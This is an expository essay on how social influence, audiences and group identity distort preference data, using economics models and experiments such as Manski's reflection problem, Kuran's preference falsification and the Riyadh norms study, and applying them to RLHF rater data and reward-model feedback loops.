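Here y is the formality of a worker's emails on a scale from 0 to 10, m is the level they would choose if they ignored everyone else, ȳ is their office average, and b, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to fitting in. Their best choice is y = (1 − b)m + bȳ. If m is 4, ȳ is 6 and b is 0.5, the worker chooses 5. But someone who ignores colleagues and has a private ideal of 5 makes the same choice, so a learner with data from only this office can't distinguish the two.

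Comparing several offices seems a natural way to find out. Let x be a worker's seniority, and let x̄ be the average seniority in the office. Economists commonly write

$$y = a + b\bar{y} + c\bar{x} + dx$$

and call it the linear-in-means model. It also includes chance variation between workers, which averages out in a large office. The coefficient b measures what Manski calls an endogenous effect, in which people respond to what others in the group do. The coefficient c measures a contextual effect, in which they respond to what others in the group are like. A junior worker might write formally because colleagues write formally, or because senior colleagues will read the emails, however those colleagues write themselves. The people in an office may also write alike because they follow the same style guide or because the firm hires similar people. Manski calls these correlated effects. Leaving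 them out, as the equation does, makes the problem easier than it would be in practice.

The office average is itself made up of the workers' choices. Taking the average of both sides of the equation gives

$$\bar{y} = a + b\bar{y} + (c+d)\bar{x}$$

and solving for ȳ, provided b is less than 1, gives

$$\bar{y} = \frac{a + (c+d)\bar{x}}{1-b}$$

Putting this back into the first equation removes ȳ and leaves what economists call the reduced form, which contains only things that people's choices did not help to determine:

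$$y = \frac{a}{1-b} + \frac{bd + c}{1-b}\,\bar{x} + dx$$

A researcher with data from enough offices can estimate the three numbers in this equation, but there are four unknowns. Suppose the estimates turn out to be 2, 1 and 1, so that y = 2 + x̄ + x. At least two explanations fit:

| | a | b | c | d | Reduced form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers imitate their colleagues' emails | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | y = 2 + x̄ + x |
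| Workers respond to their colleagues' seniority | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | y = 2 + x̄ + x |

In an office with an average seniority of 2, both explanations predict that a worker with seniority 1 will choose a formality of 5, and that the office average will be 6. The first adds a constant of 1, half the office's average formality (3) and the worker's own seniority (1). The second adds a constant of 2, the office's average seniority (2) and the worker's own seniority (1). The two explanations make the same predictions for every worker in every office, so more data would not distinguish them. Any weight b below 1 on average formality fits equally well if the constant a is 2(1 − b), the weight c on average seniority is 1 − 2b, and the weight d on the worker's own seniority is 1.

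The explanations predict different effects from an intervention. If something outside the office raises the average formality of its emails by 1 without changing anyone's seniority, a worker who imitates colleagues will make their own emails more formal by 0.5, while one who responds to seniority won't change theirs.

The two explanations also predict different effects for policies aimed at individuals. Suppose a training course makes each worker want to write one point more formally, whatever the others do. The average rises by 1 under the second explanation but by 2 under the first, because each worker also responds to the change in everyone else. Manski describes the same feedback in schools. If pupils' achievement depends on their classmates' achievement, tutoring some pupils can help the rest, whose gains then help the tutored pupils a little more.

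Manski named this the reflection problem, after the difficulty of telling whether a mirror image causes a person's movements or reflects them. The problem becomes much worse if the researcher doesn't know who belongs to which group. The average choice in a group is by definition the average of its members' choices, so individual choices always rise one for one with the group average. If a researcher sorted the workers by month of birth instead of by office, the data would still appear to show that people born in May copy others born in May. Manski concludes that records of behaviour alone can never disprove a researcher's suspicion that there is influence within some group.

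### What happens when everyone uses the same system

A reward model is usually trained on even less information than this imaginary researcher has. A typical preference dataset does not record what the rater's colleagues write or how senior they are. Raters also share working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that they are mostly paid workers inside managed production systems, and argues that these conditions can plausibly shift what they reward. In Manski's terms this would be a correlated effect, and a developer could mistake it for agreement about what makes a good reply.

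None of this matters much while other people's behaviour stays the same. If the junior worker prefers a formality of 5, the reward model can learn that preference whatever the reason for it. Suppose the firm then gives her colleagues an assistant that writes more formally than they did, and the office average rises from 6 to 7. She now prefers 5.5 if she imitates colleagues, but still prefers 5 if she responds to their seniority. The developer could not have predicted which level she would prefer from any amount of data collected before the release.

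Retraining on new comparisons helps, but it can also amplify an error. Suppose everyone in the office uses the assistant, and each version writes one point more formally than its users prefer, perhaps because the reward model slightly overvalues formality. If workers respond only to seniority, they keep preferring a formality of 6 on average and the assistant keeps writing at 7. If they also imitate the emails around them, the first version shifts their average preference to 6.5. The developer retrains on their new answers, and the next version writes at 7.5, which moves their preference to 6.75. The emails eventually settle at 8 and the workers' preference at 7, so a one-point error has become a two-point change in how the office writes, even though the developer measured the workers' preferences accurately every time.

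Machine learning researchers study loops like this as performative prediction, which covers any case where using a model changes the data it later receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, its release shifts the data, and the model is no longer the best one for the new data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the idea to reward models. It calls a reward model performatively stable if retraining it on the data produced by its own use gives the same model. Repeated retraining may not lead to a stable model, because a small change in the reward can greatly change what the language model writes. In this case the language model's outputs shift the data, and people's responses to one another would also shift them.

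Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which users' preferences also change. In each round, a model generates several outputs, users pick one with probabilities given by a version of the Bradley–Terry formula, and developers train the next model on the picks. Users' preferences then shift part of the way towards what the new model produces. If developers train only on the picks, an output with a large enough initial advantage eventually becomes the only one the model produces, and users come to prefer it. Which output wins depends on the starting conditions, much as different songs won in different Music Lab worlds.

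Adding enough fixed reference data from outside the loop gives a single long-run outcome, whatever the starting point. One bound in the proof, on how strongly each round's outputs can affect the next, would require reference data to make up more than five-sixths of the training data, though less may be enough in practice. Somebody also has to choose the reference data, which help determine where users' preferences end up. Wei and colleagues assume that users drift towards what they see, but how far real users do so is hard to measure, for the same reasons that b is hard to estimate.

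Relative standing causes a different problem. Suppose raters prefer polished job applications to plain ones, partly because polished ones stand out. A reward model learns this preference, and soon every applicant has an assistant that polishes applications. Polish then no longer helps anyone stand out, but each applicant still prefers the polished version because a plain one would now put them behind. New comparisons therefore look just like the old ones. The loss comes through the term for what others have, which cancels out of every comparison one applicant makes, so retraining on new comparisons would not reveal it.

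### Ways round the problem

How much a researcher can learn depends on what they already know about the social structure and what data they have on individuals. *Linear Social Interactions Models* (Blume, Brock and colleagues, 2015) works through what is possible under different assumptions about both. Most solutions rely on something that changes other people's choices without directly affecting the person whose response the researcher wants to measure.

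With a map of who influences whom, researchers can use the characteristics of friends of friends to separate endogenous from contextual effects. In the office example, all the workers respond to the same average. Suppose instead that Ann pays attention only to Bea, and Bea only to Cal. If Cal's seniority is related to how Ann writes, the influence must have passed through Bea's emails, because Ann pays no attention to Cal.

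*Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (Canen and Chadha, 2026) shows that the method works poorly in very sparse or very dense networks. Few people in a very sparse network have friends of friends, while in a very dense one, friends of friends are nearly the same people as friends. A well-known study of alumni ties in the US Congress used a network in which more than half of the members had no ties. When Canen and Chadha reanalysed a study of alliances and conflict in the Second Congo War with methods suited to weak data, the estimates became so imprecise that they were compatible with no effect.

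Preference datasets are unlikely to support this approach. A developer could record which raters work together, but most of the people who influence a rater's taste in emails are not raters. A company that runs a messaging service might have a suitable network, but using it would raise privacy concerns.

Random assignment is more practical, but it matters what the researcher randomises. Some universities assign roommates at random, which prevents similar students from choosing each other. But a hard-working roommate brings both habits and a family background, so a researcher can't tell which of them had the effect. *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (2026) notes that methods for the reflection problem remain limited even with random groups, and proposes one that assumes the chance influences on each person are independent. Under that assumption,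 if roommates' results are correlated in ways that their backgrounds can't explain, their behaviour must be affecting each other.

Music Lab avoided the problem by randomising what participants saw of other people's choices. A developer building a preference dataset could do the same quite cheaply by dividing raters at random into separate pools and showing each rater how earlier raters in their pool had voted. Differences between the pools would show how strongly raters follow one another. But someone might ignore a crowd of anonymous raters and still copy their colleagues, so the result would not establish how an office responds to a new assistant.

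The best evidence on whether people influence each other's preferences would come from an event that changes some people's behaviour for reasons unrelated to those around them. Developers create such events whenever they release a product. A firm could give the assistant to a random half of the staff in some offices and to nobody in others, then ask the staff without it which emails they prefer. If their preferences changed only in the offices where colleagues had the assistant, the colleagues' emails would be the likely cause, though the firm would have to rule out other changes that came with the assistant, such as a new style guide. Developers could collect the necessary data (the date, the workplace and the share of colleagues using the system) if they planned for it before the release.

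Some researchers rely on assumptions instead. The two explanations of the office data match exactly only because the model is linear and everyone responds to the current average. In *Identification of Social Interactions*, Blume, Brock and colleagues (2010) show that the explanations usually stop matching if people's response to the average follows a known curve, or if they respond to last year's average. With preference data, the Bradley–Terry formula could serve as the curve, but the estimate of social influence would then depend on the formula having exactly the right shape, which even its defenders don't claim. Manski argues that such findings are only as credible as the assumptions behind them. Blume and colleagues agree that the findings call for modesty, but think it would be wrong to dismiss them.

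Manski favors running experiments and asking people directly. He found little evidence to support economists' traditional distrust of such questions, which rests on the view that respondents have no reason to answer carefully or honestly. A developer could ask raters whose opinion they had in mind, what they think most of their colleagues would choose, and whether they would choose differently if their colleagues did. The answers would at least help identify the reference group, which the developer can't infer from choices alone. They would be less reliable where people dislike admitting that they follow others.

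## Preferences stated for an audience

Someone who copies their colleagues may deny it in a survey because they want to seem independent. Their answer then depends partly on who they think will see it. A reputational payoff is what a person gains or loses because others see their choice or answer. Economists have modelled such payoffs since the 1970s, and their models help explain when a public answer is still a good guide to someone's tastes.

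### Signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) introduced the standard model of signalling. Employers can't observe how productive an applicant will be, but they can see the applicant's education. Suppose some workers produce 1 unit of output and others produce 2, and education makes nobody more productive. A year of education costs the less productive workers 1 unit and the more productive ones half a unit, because they find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would get 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if they studied for that long, so they are better off accepting 1. More productive workers get 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, so they study. Employers find that educated workers do produce more, so they have no reason to change what they pay.

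A learner that treated these choices as revealed preferences would infer that productive workers enjoy education, although in this example nobody does. It would still correctly predict who studies, until employers found another way to identify good workers.

People often have more than one audience. *Peer Pressure and Job Market Signaling* models a person who wants both high wages and acceptance by a peer group, but the education that impresses employers can lead the peers to reject them. In the model, there are always some people who differ in ability but choose the same amount of education. If people are not too patient, everyone the group accepts chooses the same amount, so employers can't use education to tell accepted members apart.

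### Why people with different tastes make the same choice

The economist B. Douglas Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, applied signalling to social life in general. In his model, people earn esteem for the tastes that others believe they have, and others can only infer those tastes from what people do. Hallman and Spiro (2022), in *A Theory of Hypocrisy*, write a simplified version as

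$$u(x,t) = g(t-x) + \lambda s(x)$$

Here t is the person's real taste and x is the choice they make in public. The function g is highest when the two match and falls as the gap between them grows, so it reflects what the person loses by misrepresenting their taste. The term s(x) is the esteem that others give to people who choose x, and λ (lambda) is how much the person cares about that esteem.

Suppose each member of an office book club names a favourite from a literary novel, a thriller and a celebrity memoir, and each book is the real favourite of a third of the club. The club most admires people who like the literary novel. The three tastes are numbered 0, 1 and 5, in that order, and a person whose taste is known to the others has esteem of 0, −1 or −5. Naming a book other than their real favourite lowers a person's utility by the square of the difference between the two books' numbers.

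If λ is 3, a thriller reader loses 3 points of utility by telling the truth. If she names the literary novel instead, she loses 1 point for the pretence. The other members know that thriller readers do this, so they consider her equally likely to have a taste of 0 or 1, and she loses another 1.5 points. Her total loss is 2.5, so she names the novel. A memoir reader loses 15 points by telling the truth, but he would lose 26.5 by naming the literary novel and 19 by naming the thriller, even if everyone believed him, so he names the memoir. If λ is only 0.5, the thriller reader loses half a point by telling the truth and at least 1 by pretending, so everyone is honest.

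With the higher λ, two-thirds of the club name the literary novel, twice as many as prefer it. The members allow for the pretence when they judge each other, but a learner that took their answers at face value would not. In Bernheim's general result, likewise, many people follow a single rigid standard when status matters enough compared with their own tastes, and nobody conforms when it matters little.

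The result depends on how much more people mind a large pretence than a small one. Bernheim assumes that they mind small pretences little and large ones very much, as in the book club. Hallman and Spiro show that if people mainly mind lying at all, and mind a bigger lie only slightly more, some of those with the most despised taste claim the most admired one, and nobody in between does. In the book club, some memoir readers would say they loved the literary novel while thriller readers told the truth. Hallman and Spiro cite experiments in which people roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number, and they say that those who lie tend to report the maximum. So a person who publicly gives the admired answer might have a taste close to it or as far from it as possible, and a learner can't tell which without knowing how much people mind small and large pretences.

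People may also conform without pretending. *An Experimental Investigation of Why Individuals Conform* (Zafar, 2009) distinguishes conforming to protect one's image from conforming because other people's behaviour shows what the norm is. *Understanding Conformity* (Bernheim and Exley) contrasts theories in which people's tastes stay fixed with theories in which other people change them. If the thriller reader has come to love literary novels through the club, her answer is true and a learner should believe it. Asking her again in private would help show whether she has.

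### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when someone publicly expresses a preference that differs from their private one. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. If x is that position and y is the one they take in public, they choose y to maximise

$$V(y \mid x) = R(y) + N(y \mid x)$$

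where R is the reputational payoff from others knowing them as a supporter of y, and N is the payoff from integrity, which falls as y moves away from x.

Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) distinguishes three payoffs. The intrinsic payoff comes from the outcome itself, the reputational payoff from how others respond, and the expressive payoff from speaking one's mind. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, gives the example of someone choosing a position on a scale from 0 to 100. He wants the outcome to be 30 and would feel most true to himself saying 30, but others would treat him best if he said 70. If he gives weight to all three payoffs, he will probably say something in between. The 1989 formula leaves out the intrinsic payoff because one citizen's voice has almost no effect on who governs, so the citizen weighs only the reputational payoff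 against the expressive one.

Kuran used the model to explain why revolutions surprise people. Suppose ten people all dislike their government. Two of them will say so once one other person has, a third once two have, a fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Nobody speaks first, so the government appears to have unanimous support. If one of the first two becomes slightly braver and speaks unprompted, the other joins in, then the third, and so on until all ten openly oppose the government, though nobody's private opinion of it has changed. Kuran notes that a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before he fled. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was privately telling associates that the Shah would survive.

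Actions can mislead as much as words. Kuran points out in *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) that someone who joins a riot against the government reveals only that they would rather riot than not. They may not want a change of government and may have joined because they thought it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. A preference learner can therefore record the choice to riot correctly and still wrongly infer that the person wants a new government.

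Rasmusen doubts the expressive payoff, arguing that many people have no wish to express themselves and that someone who wanted to show their individuality might say 100 precisely because everyone else said 30. He also thinks Kuran says too little about learning from others. Diners in a Korean restaurant may let one person order for the table because they trust that person's judgment, without considering their own reputations. People who say one thing alone and another in company are therefore not always falsifying their preferences.

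### What a learner infers from public answers

Kuran's distinction fits the rater who chose blunt replies when alone and tactful ones when a supervisor was reading. The rater privately scores the blunt reply one point above the tactful one, and so chooses it 73% of the time when alone. An audience adds two points to the tactful reply, which changes the gap to 1 − 2 = −1, and the rater then chooses the blunt reply only 27% of the time. A learner given equal numbers of private and public choices infers that the rater is indifferent.

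The learner's estimate depends on what share of the comparisons are public. If three-quarters are, A wins 38% of all comparisons and the learner scores B about half a point higher than A, even though the person's preferences are the same throughout.

A learner that knows which answers were public can fit the two settings separately, find a private gap of 1 and a public gap of −1, and attribute the two-point difference to the audience. If all the answers are public, it finds only the gap of −1. That could come from a private gap of 1 and an audience effect of −2, or from a private gap of −1 and no audience effect, and more public answers would not help it distinguish between the two.

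Smaller shifts are harder to interpret. Suppose the person picks A 73% of the time alone and 60% of the time when watched. The audience may favour B slightly, or the person may be nervous and choose more randomly. Randomness can move a percentage towards 50% but not past it, so only a reversal rules it out as the whole explanation.

The audience's two points also depend on what the person believes about the audience. A rater who wrongly thinks a supervisor likes tact will choose tactful replies, and the reward model will learn the rater's mistake.

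### A mistaken belief about the audience

The Saudi Arabian labour market provides good evidence that such mistakes can affect important decisions. When Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied it in *Misperceived Social Norms*, husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives took a job, and neighbours could easily see whose wife went out to work. The researchers suspected that many men privately approved of women working outside the home but thought other men did not.

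In October 2017, researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30. Each group came from one part of the city, and the average man knew 15 of the other 29. The men answered a survey on their own phones, with every other chair facing the back of the room so that neighbours couldn't see each other's screens. They gave only the last three digits of their phone numbers. The local staff had the men's names but not their answers, which the researchers received without names. The survey also asked about unemployment insurance and the minimum wage to make its main subject less conspicuous.

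Of these men, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others in his group had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

The researchers showed a random half of the men how their group had really answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men and asked what their wives had done since.

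| Outcome | Men not shown the answers | Men shown the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. Sign-ups rose from 21% to 34% among men who had not overestimated support, but changed little, from 31% to 28%, among those who had. One would expect this pattern if beliefs about other men were holding people back. But the gap between the two changes is not itself statistically significant, so this part of the evidence is only suggestive.

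The men might have been telling the researchers what they thought researchers wanted to hear. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this with a list experiment in a national online survey of about 1,500 men. One group read three statements about the labour market and reported only how many they agreed with. Another group did the same with those three statements plus the one about women working. If the groups agreed with an average of 2.0 and 2.8 statements respectively, that would imply 80% support for the extra statement without any man revealing his own view of it. Estimated support was 80% in the list experiment and 82% when men were asked directly, so there was little sign that they were exaggerating their support.

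Later, a survey company offered 291 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told a random half of the women that 82% of the men in the national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share choosing the malls from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to work there from 15% to 27%.

The main experiment included only young men with at least some college education. The follow-up results leave out about a quarter of them and rely on what the rest reported about their wives. The researchers didn't ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the group's answers, so some may have changed their own views on women working rather than their beliefs about their neighbours' views. This is less likely to be the main explanation, because the effect was about the same among men who were already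 in favour.

A man can also agree in the survey that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to. Even among the men who learned how much support there was, 68% did not sign their wives up. So it would be wrong to treat the 87% as the share of men whose behaviour hid a wish for their wives to work.

A system trained only on visible behaviour would have made a larger mistake in the other direction. In the national survey, 4% of the men had a wife working outside the home, which such a system might easily have read as near-universal opposition. Men's behaviour depended partly on a false belief about one another, and this was detectable only because the experiment changed that belief.

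### Do raters have an audience?

The men in Riyadh had to go on living among their neighbours. People paid to compare chatbot replies often work alone, and the chatbot's users never learn who rated its answers, so raters should usually have much less reputation at stake than the men did.

A rater may also gain little by answering truthfully. One comparison among many thousands hardly changes the finished model, so a rater has about as little influence on the outcome as Kuran's citizen. A rater also gives up little integrity by calling one summary slightly better than another while thinking the opposite. Without a strong reason to choose either option, even a faint wish to please someone could determine the rater's answer.

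Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. When they removed the least consistent raters from preference data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They did not test whether an audience influenced raters. Their argument is also a problem for Kuran's model, because a rater with no private preference can't falsify one. Hiding such a rater's answers from a supervisor would remove one cue but would not reveal an existing preference.

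A rater's most likely audience is their employer. The InstructGPT raters, for example, could ask the researchers questions, so they had some idea of what the researchers wanted. A rater may also fear losing work if their answers look unusual. *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity* (2023) reports an experiment in which people answering questions about facts, taste and creativity conformed more when they might be singled out for punishment. A rater who expects the company to drop whoever disagrees most with the others has a similar incentive, although the participants in the experiment were not raters. Some raters may instead imagine a journalist or the public reading their answers, particularly on subjects such as race or religion.

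If working conditions push most raters in the same direction, hiring more of them will not cancel the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* calls such a bias "plausible and testable" but does not show that it exists. No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether raters are named or watched and then compared the reward models trained on their answers.

Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. A developer could tell some raters that their answers will be anonymous and others that a supervisor will review their answers by name. If being watched shifted the gap between two evenly matched replies by 0.2 points, the share choosing the favoured reply would rise from 50% to 55%. Detecting this would usually take about 1,600 comparisons in each group, or more if each rater supplied many of them. The replies should include some on sensitive subjects, where an audience is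 most likely to matter. The experiment would find only the effects of an audience. Raters may also change their answers to teach the AI something, or reward replies that agree with the user, whether or not anyone is watching.

### Simulated survey respondents

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. Survey researchers have long tried to reduce it by promising anonymity or by asking what "most people" think. Some now use language models in place of human respondents, but the models' answers may have the same bias.

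In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) compared answers from a 2020 survey of American voters with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. They gave each model 5,441 descriptions of invented respondents, with details such as age, race and party, and asked how each person would answer questions on subjects such as refugees and health insurance. For nine questions, they labelled one end of the scale as socially desirable, such as more government help with health insurance costs.

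They then measured how much further the simulated answers leaned towards the desirable end than the real ones, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.22 for the smaller Llama model, 0.12 for the larger one and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of addressing the model as "you", brought the smaller Llama and GPT-4.1-mini closer to the real answers but did not help the larger Llama. Promising that nobody would judge the answers did not reliably improve the results for either Llama model and moved GPT-4.1-mini further from the real answers.

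The labels make these results difficult to interpret. On all nine questions, the desirable answer was also the more left-wing one, so a model that leans left would get the same scores as one that favours desirable answers. The questions on drug addiction and gender roles provide a cleaner test because they divided left and right only weakly. GPT-4.1-mini leaned well towards the desirable answer on drug addiction (0.30) but slightly away from it on gender roles (−0.05). The real respondents may also have adjusted their answers to look good, in which case the study measured only how much more the models did so. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

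A language model has no reputation to protect, so any such bias must come from how people built it. Chapala and colleagues suspect it comes from training that discourages models from repeating stereotypes. Another possible source is the text models learn from, most of which people wrote for others to read. In either case, an audience's influence could persist in a model's answers when nobody is watching. The study did not test where the bias came from, so it is weak evidence about whether raters misreport their preferences.

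### When people want the reputation

Removing the influence of an audience could also remove something people want. Hodrick and Bernheim (1996), in *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption*, model buyers who pay extra to advertise their wealth. An assistant that found such a buyer an identical watch without the brand name would have misunderstood the request. A reputation can also be useful as well as pleasant. *Social status and economic performance* (1998) observes that recognition brings successful researchers offers of work and helps those making the offers find able people.

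This is a good objection to ignoring reputation altogether, but a weaker one to collecting answers in private. In an anonymous survey, the buyer may still name the expensive watch because he plans to wear it in public and would benefit from others seeing it. Anonymity removes only the benefit of others seeing his answer.

Preference data should distinguish between the audience for the text and the audience for the rating. A rater comparing two cover letters should consider how an employer would react, because the applicant wants to impress one. But if a rater picks a vague reply to a medical question because it will look responsible to a supervisor, the patient who reads it gains nothing. Developers can tell raters who will read the finished text while keeping the ratings private.

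The distinction no longer holds when stating the preference is the public act. A woman may offer £50 to a collection in front of her colleagues, although she would have given £10 in secret. She may be glad of a reputation for generosity, and an assistant that quietly sent £10 on her behalf would embarrass her. Some people also prefer the way they behave in company. A man who laughs at a cruel joke when alone may be relieved that he doesn't repeat it to his friends.

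Some people protect their reputation based on a mistaken belief about what their audience thinks, as many of the men in Riyadh did, and correct information can change what they choose. The thriller reader in the book club, by contrast, knows that other members pretend too, and she is still better off pretending because of how the club judges people. She might prefer a club where nobody cared what she read, but a record of the books she names in this one could not reveal that.

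## Tastes and opinions that come with group membership

Some members of the office book club prefer the literary novel and would say so on an anonymous form, but they may prefer it because of the groups they belong to. A social identity is a person's sense of belonging to a social category, such as a class, profession or political party, that has norms for how its members should behave. If people tend to like what their group likes, a learner might predict their preferences from a group label, though the accuracy of those predictions depends on how the group influences them.

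### Taste and class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that taste expresses people's class position and helps to maintain it. In his view, people acquire lasting dispositions from the conditions they grow up in. A girl whose parents play Bach at home learns to enjoy Bach without effort, and perhaps to find other music vulgar. Teachers and employers take her ease with high culture as a sign of talent, which helps her keep her parents' position. Bourdieu called this kind of knowledge cultural capital, because families can pass it on and their children can turn it into good jobs.

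His evidence included a 1960s survey that asked about 1,200 people in France to pick their three favourite pieces of music from a list of sixteen. About half of the manual workers picked *The Blue Danube*, and almost none picked Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. About a third of the university teachers and artists picked the Bach, and hardly any picked the waltz. The survey shows that taste and class were linked in France at that time, but it can't show whether taste helped to keep anyone in their class.

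In 1996, Richard Peterson and Roger Kern raised a serious difficulty for Bourdieu's theory of taste. They compared American surveys from 1982 and 1992 and found that lovers of opera and classical music had come to like more kinds of popular music, and liked more of them than other people did. If a surgeon enjoys country music as much as her patients do, her taste does less to set her apart. Bourdieu's defenders reply that broad taste can itself mark status, as when someone can talk knowledgeably about both street food and expensive restaurants. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since both narrow and broad tastes now support it.

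The learner's data lacks the person's class, including the class they grew up in. Adding a class label would improve the learner's guesses, but only to a limited extent. Two-thirds of the university teachers and artists did not pick the Bach, so a learner that predicted they would all pick it would be wrong about two-thirds of them.

### Identity in the utility function

Bourdieu treats the group as the source of people's tastes. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, instead add identity to an economist's utility function, alongside ordinary tastes. For a person j,

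$$U_j = U_j(a_j, a_{-j}, I_j)$$

where a<sub>j</sub> is what the person does, a<sub>−j</sub> is what everyone else does and I<sub>j</sub> is the person's identity, or self-image. Identity in turn depends on several things:

$$I_j = I_j(a_j, a_{-j};\, c_j, \varepsilon_j, P)$$

Here c<sub>j</sub> stands for the social categories in which the person places themselves and others, and ε<sub>j</sub> (epsilon) for the person's own characteristics. P stands for prescriptions, which describe the ideal member of each category and how members should behave. People may gain from belonging to a high-status category, from resembling its ideal and from behaving as it prescribes. A male nurse may love his work and still feel uneasy because many people see nursing as a woman's job. Other people's actions matter too. A man on a building site may feel less masculine when a woman joins the crew.

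Akerlof and Kranton's main example has two categories, Green and Red, and two activities, here called football and choir. Everyone at a school thinks of themselves as Green. Greens are supposed to play football, and choir is for Reds. Jo likes football, but Sam would rather sing. Each gets 10 points of utility from the activity they like and none from the other. If Sam sings, he loses 4 points because he no longer feels like a true Green. Jo loses 5 because seeing another Green sing threatens her own identity. She can get those 5 points back by mocking Sam, which takes 3 points from her and 8 from him.

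If Jo kept quiet, Sam would get 10 − 4 = 6 points from singing. But Jo would regain more points by mocking him than she would lose, so he expects her to do it, which would leave him with −2. He plays football instead and gets 0. A learner that recorded his choice would infer that he likes football.

Suppose singing lowered Sam's self-image by 12 points instead of 4. He would play football even if Jo would never find out about the singing, because he would think less of himself for singing. At school the two versions of Sam behave identically. In another town, where nobody knew him, only the Sam who loses 4 points would join a choir. Identity can therefore affect choices nobody else sees, unlike the reputational payoffs in Kuran's model.

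The example also involves a conflict that better data would not settle. If the school punished mockery heavily enough to stop it, Sam would sing and gain 6 points, but Jo would lose 5. Akerlof and Kranton point out that no policy can protect Sam from Jo's response and also protect Jo from the discomfort his singing causes her.

A group label wouldn't help here, since Jo and Sam are both Green. The learner would need to know what each of them thinks a Green should do, how much it would hurt them to break the rule, and how others would react.

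### Party labels on policies

Members of a group usually share more than an identity, which makes it hard to tell what effect the identity itself has. Akerlof and Kranton cite experiments that avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to meaningless groups, such as "odd" and "even". Participants gave more rewards to people with the same label, even though their choices were anonymous and did not affect their own pay.

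In *Party Over Policy*, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) used real political groups and varied what each group was said to support. He recruited students who had earlier described themselves as strongly liberal Democrats or as conservative Republicans, and told them the study was about memory. Each read an invented newspaper report on a state welfare policy that was either generous or harsh. The generous policy paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, for up to eight years, with full medical insurance. The harsh one paid $250 a month for at most a year and a half, with partial insurance. Cohen randomly varied whether the report described the policy as backed by 95% of Democratic lawmakers and 10% of Republicans, or the reverse. The 72 students in the final analysis rated the policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

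| Policy | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Harsh, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals rated a harsh policy from their own party well above a generous one from the other party, while conservatives preferred a generous policy from their own party to a harsh one from the other. In a second experiment, some liberal students read the policies without party labels and rated the generous one at 4.75 and the harsh one at 3.31, so the content mattered to them when they had no label to go by.

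The students denied following their party. When Cohen asked what had shaped their opinion, they rated the influence of the policy's details at 5.71 out of 7 and of their own philosophy of government at 5.88, but rated the influence of the typical Democrat's or Republican's beliefs at only 3.25. Asking people directly about social influences, as Manski suggests, would not have worked well here.

An audience does not seem to explain the result either. In another version, 29 liberal students put unsigned questionnaires into sealed envelopes and dropped them in a box. Their average support for the generous policy was still lower when Democrats opposed it in the report, at 4.07 compared with 5.20.

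Cohen thinks that the label changes what people take the policy to be. A Republican who hears that his party supports a job-training programme may picture it teaching useful skills, when he might otherwise have pictured it giving money away. In a fourth experiment, he found that party labels changed both the facts students assumed about a policy and the values they connected with it. If he is right, the students' values may have stayed the same while their idea of the policy changed. Trusting one's party could also be a sensible shortcut for someone who doesn't know how far $250 a month goes, but students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party just as much.

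These were small samples of committed partisans, and most of the reports also quoted politicians arguing for or against the policy. Larger studies have found weaker effects. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, took 70 real news articles about political proposals, prepared versions with and without the parties' positions, and tested them on 12,177 Americans. The party positions had mostly modest effects on opinions.

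Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, report two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party labels, but getting people to think harder did not. The NOMIS Foundation's summary of the work, *Policy over party*, adds that some people may use policy details to work out which position fits their social group. Party labels probably influence opinions in ordinary life, but much less than they did in Cohen's laboratory.

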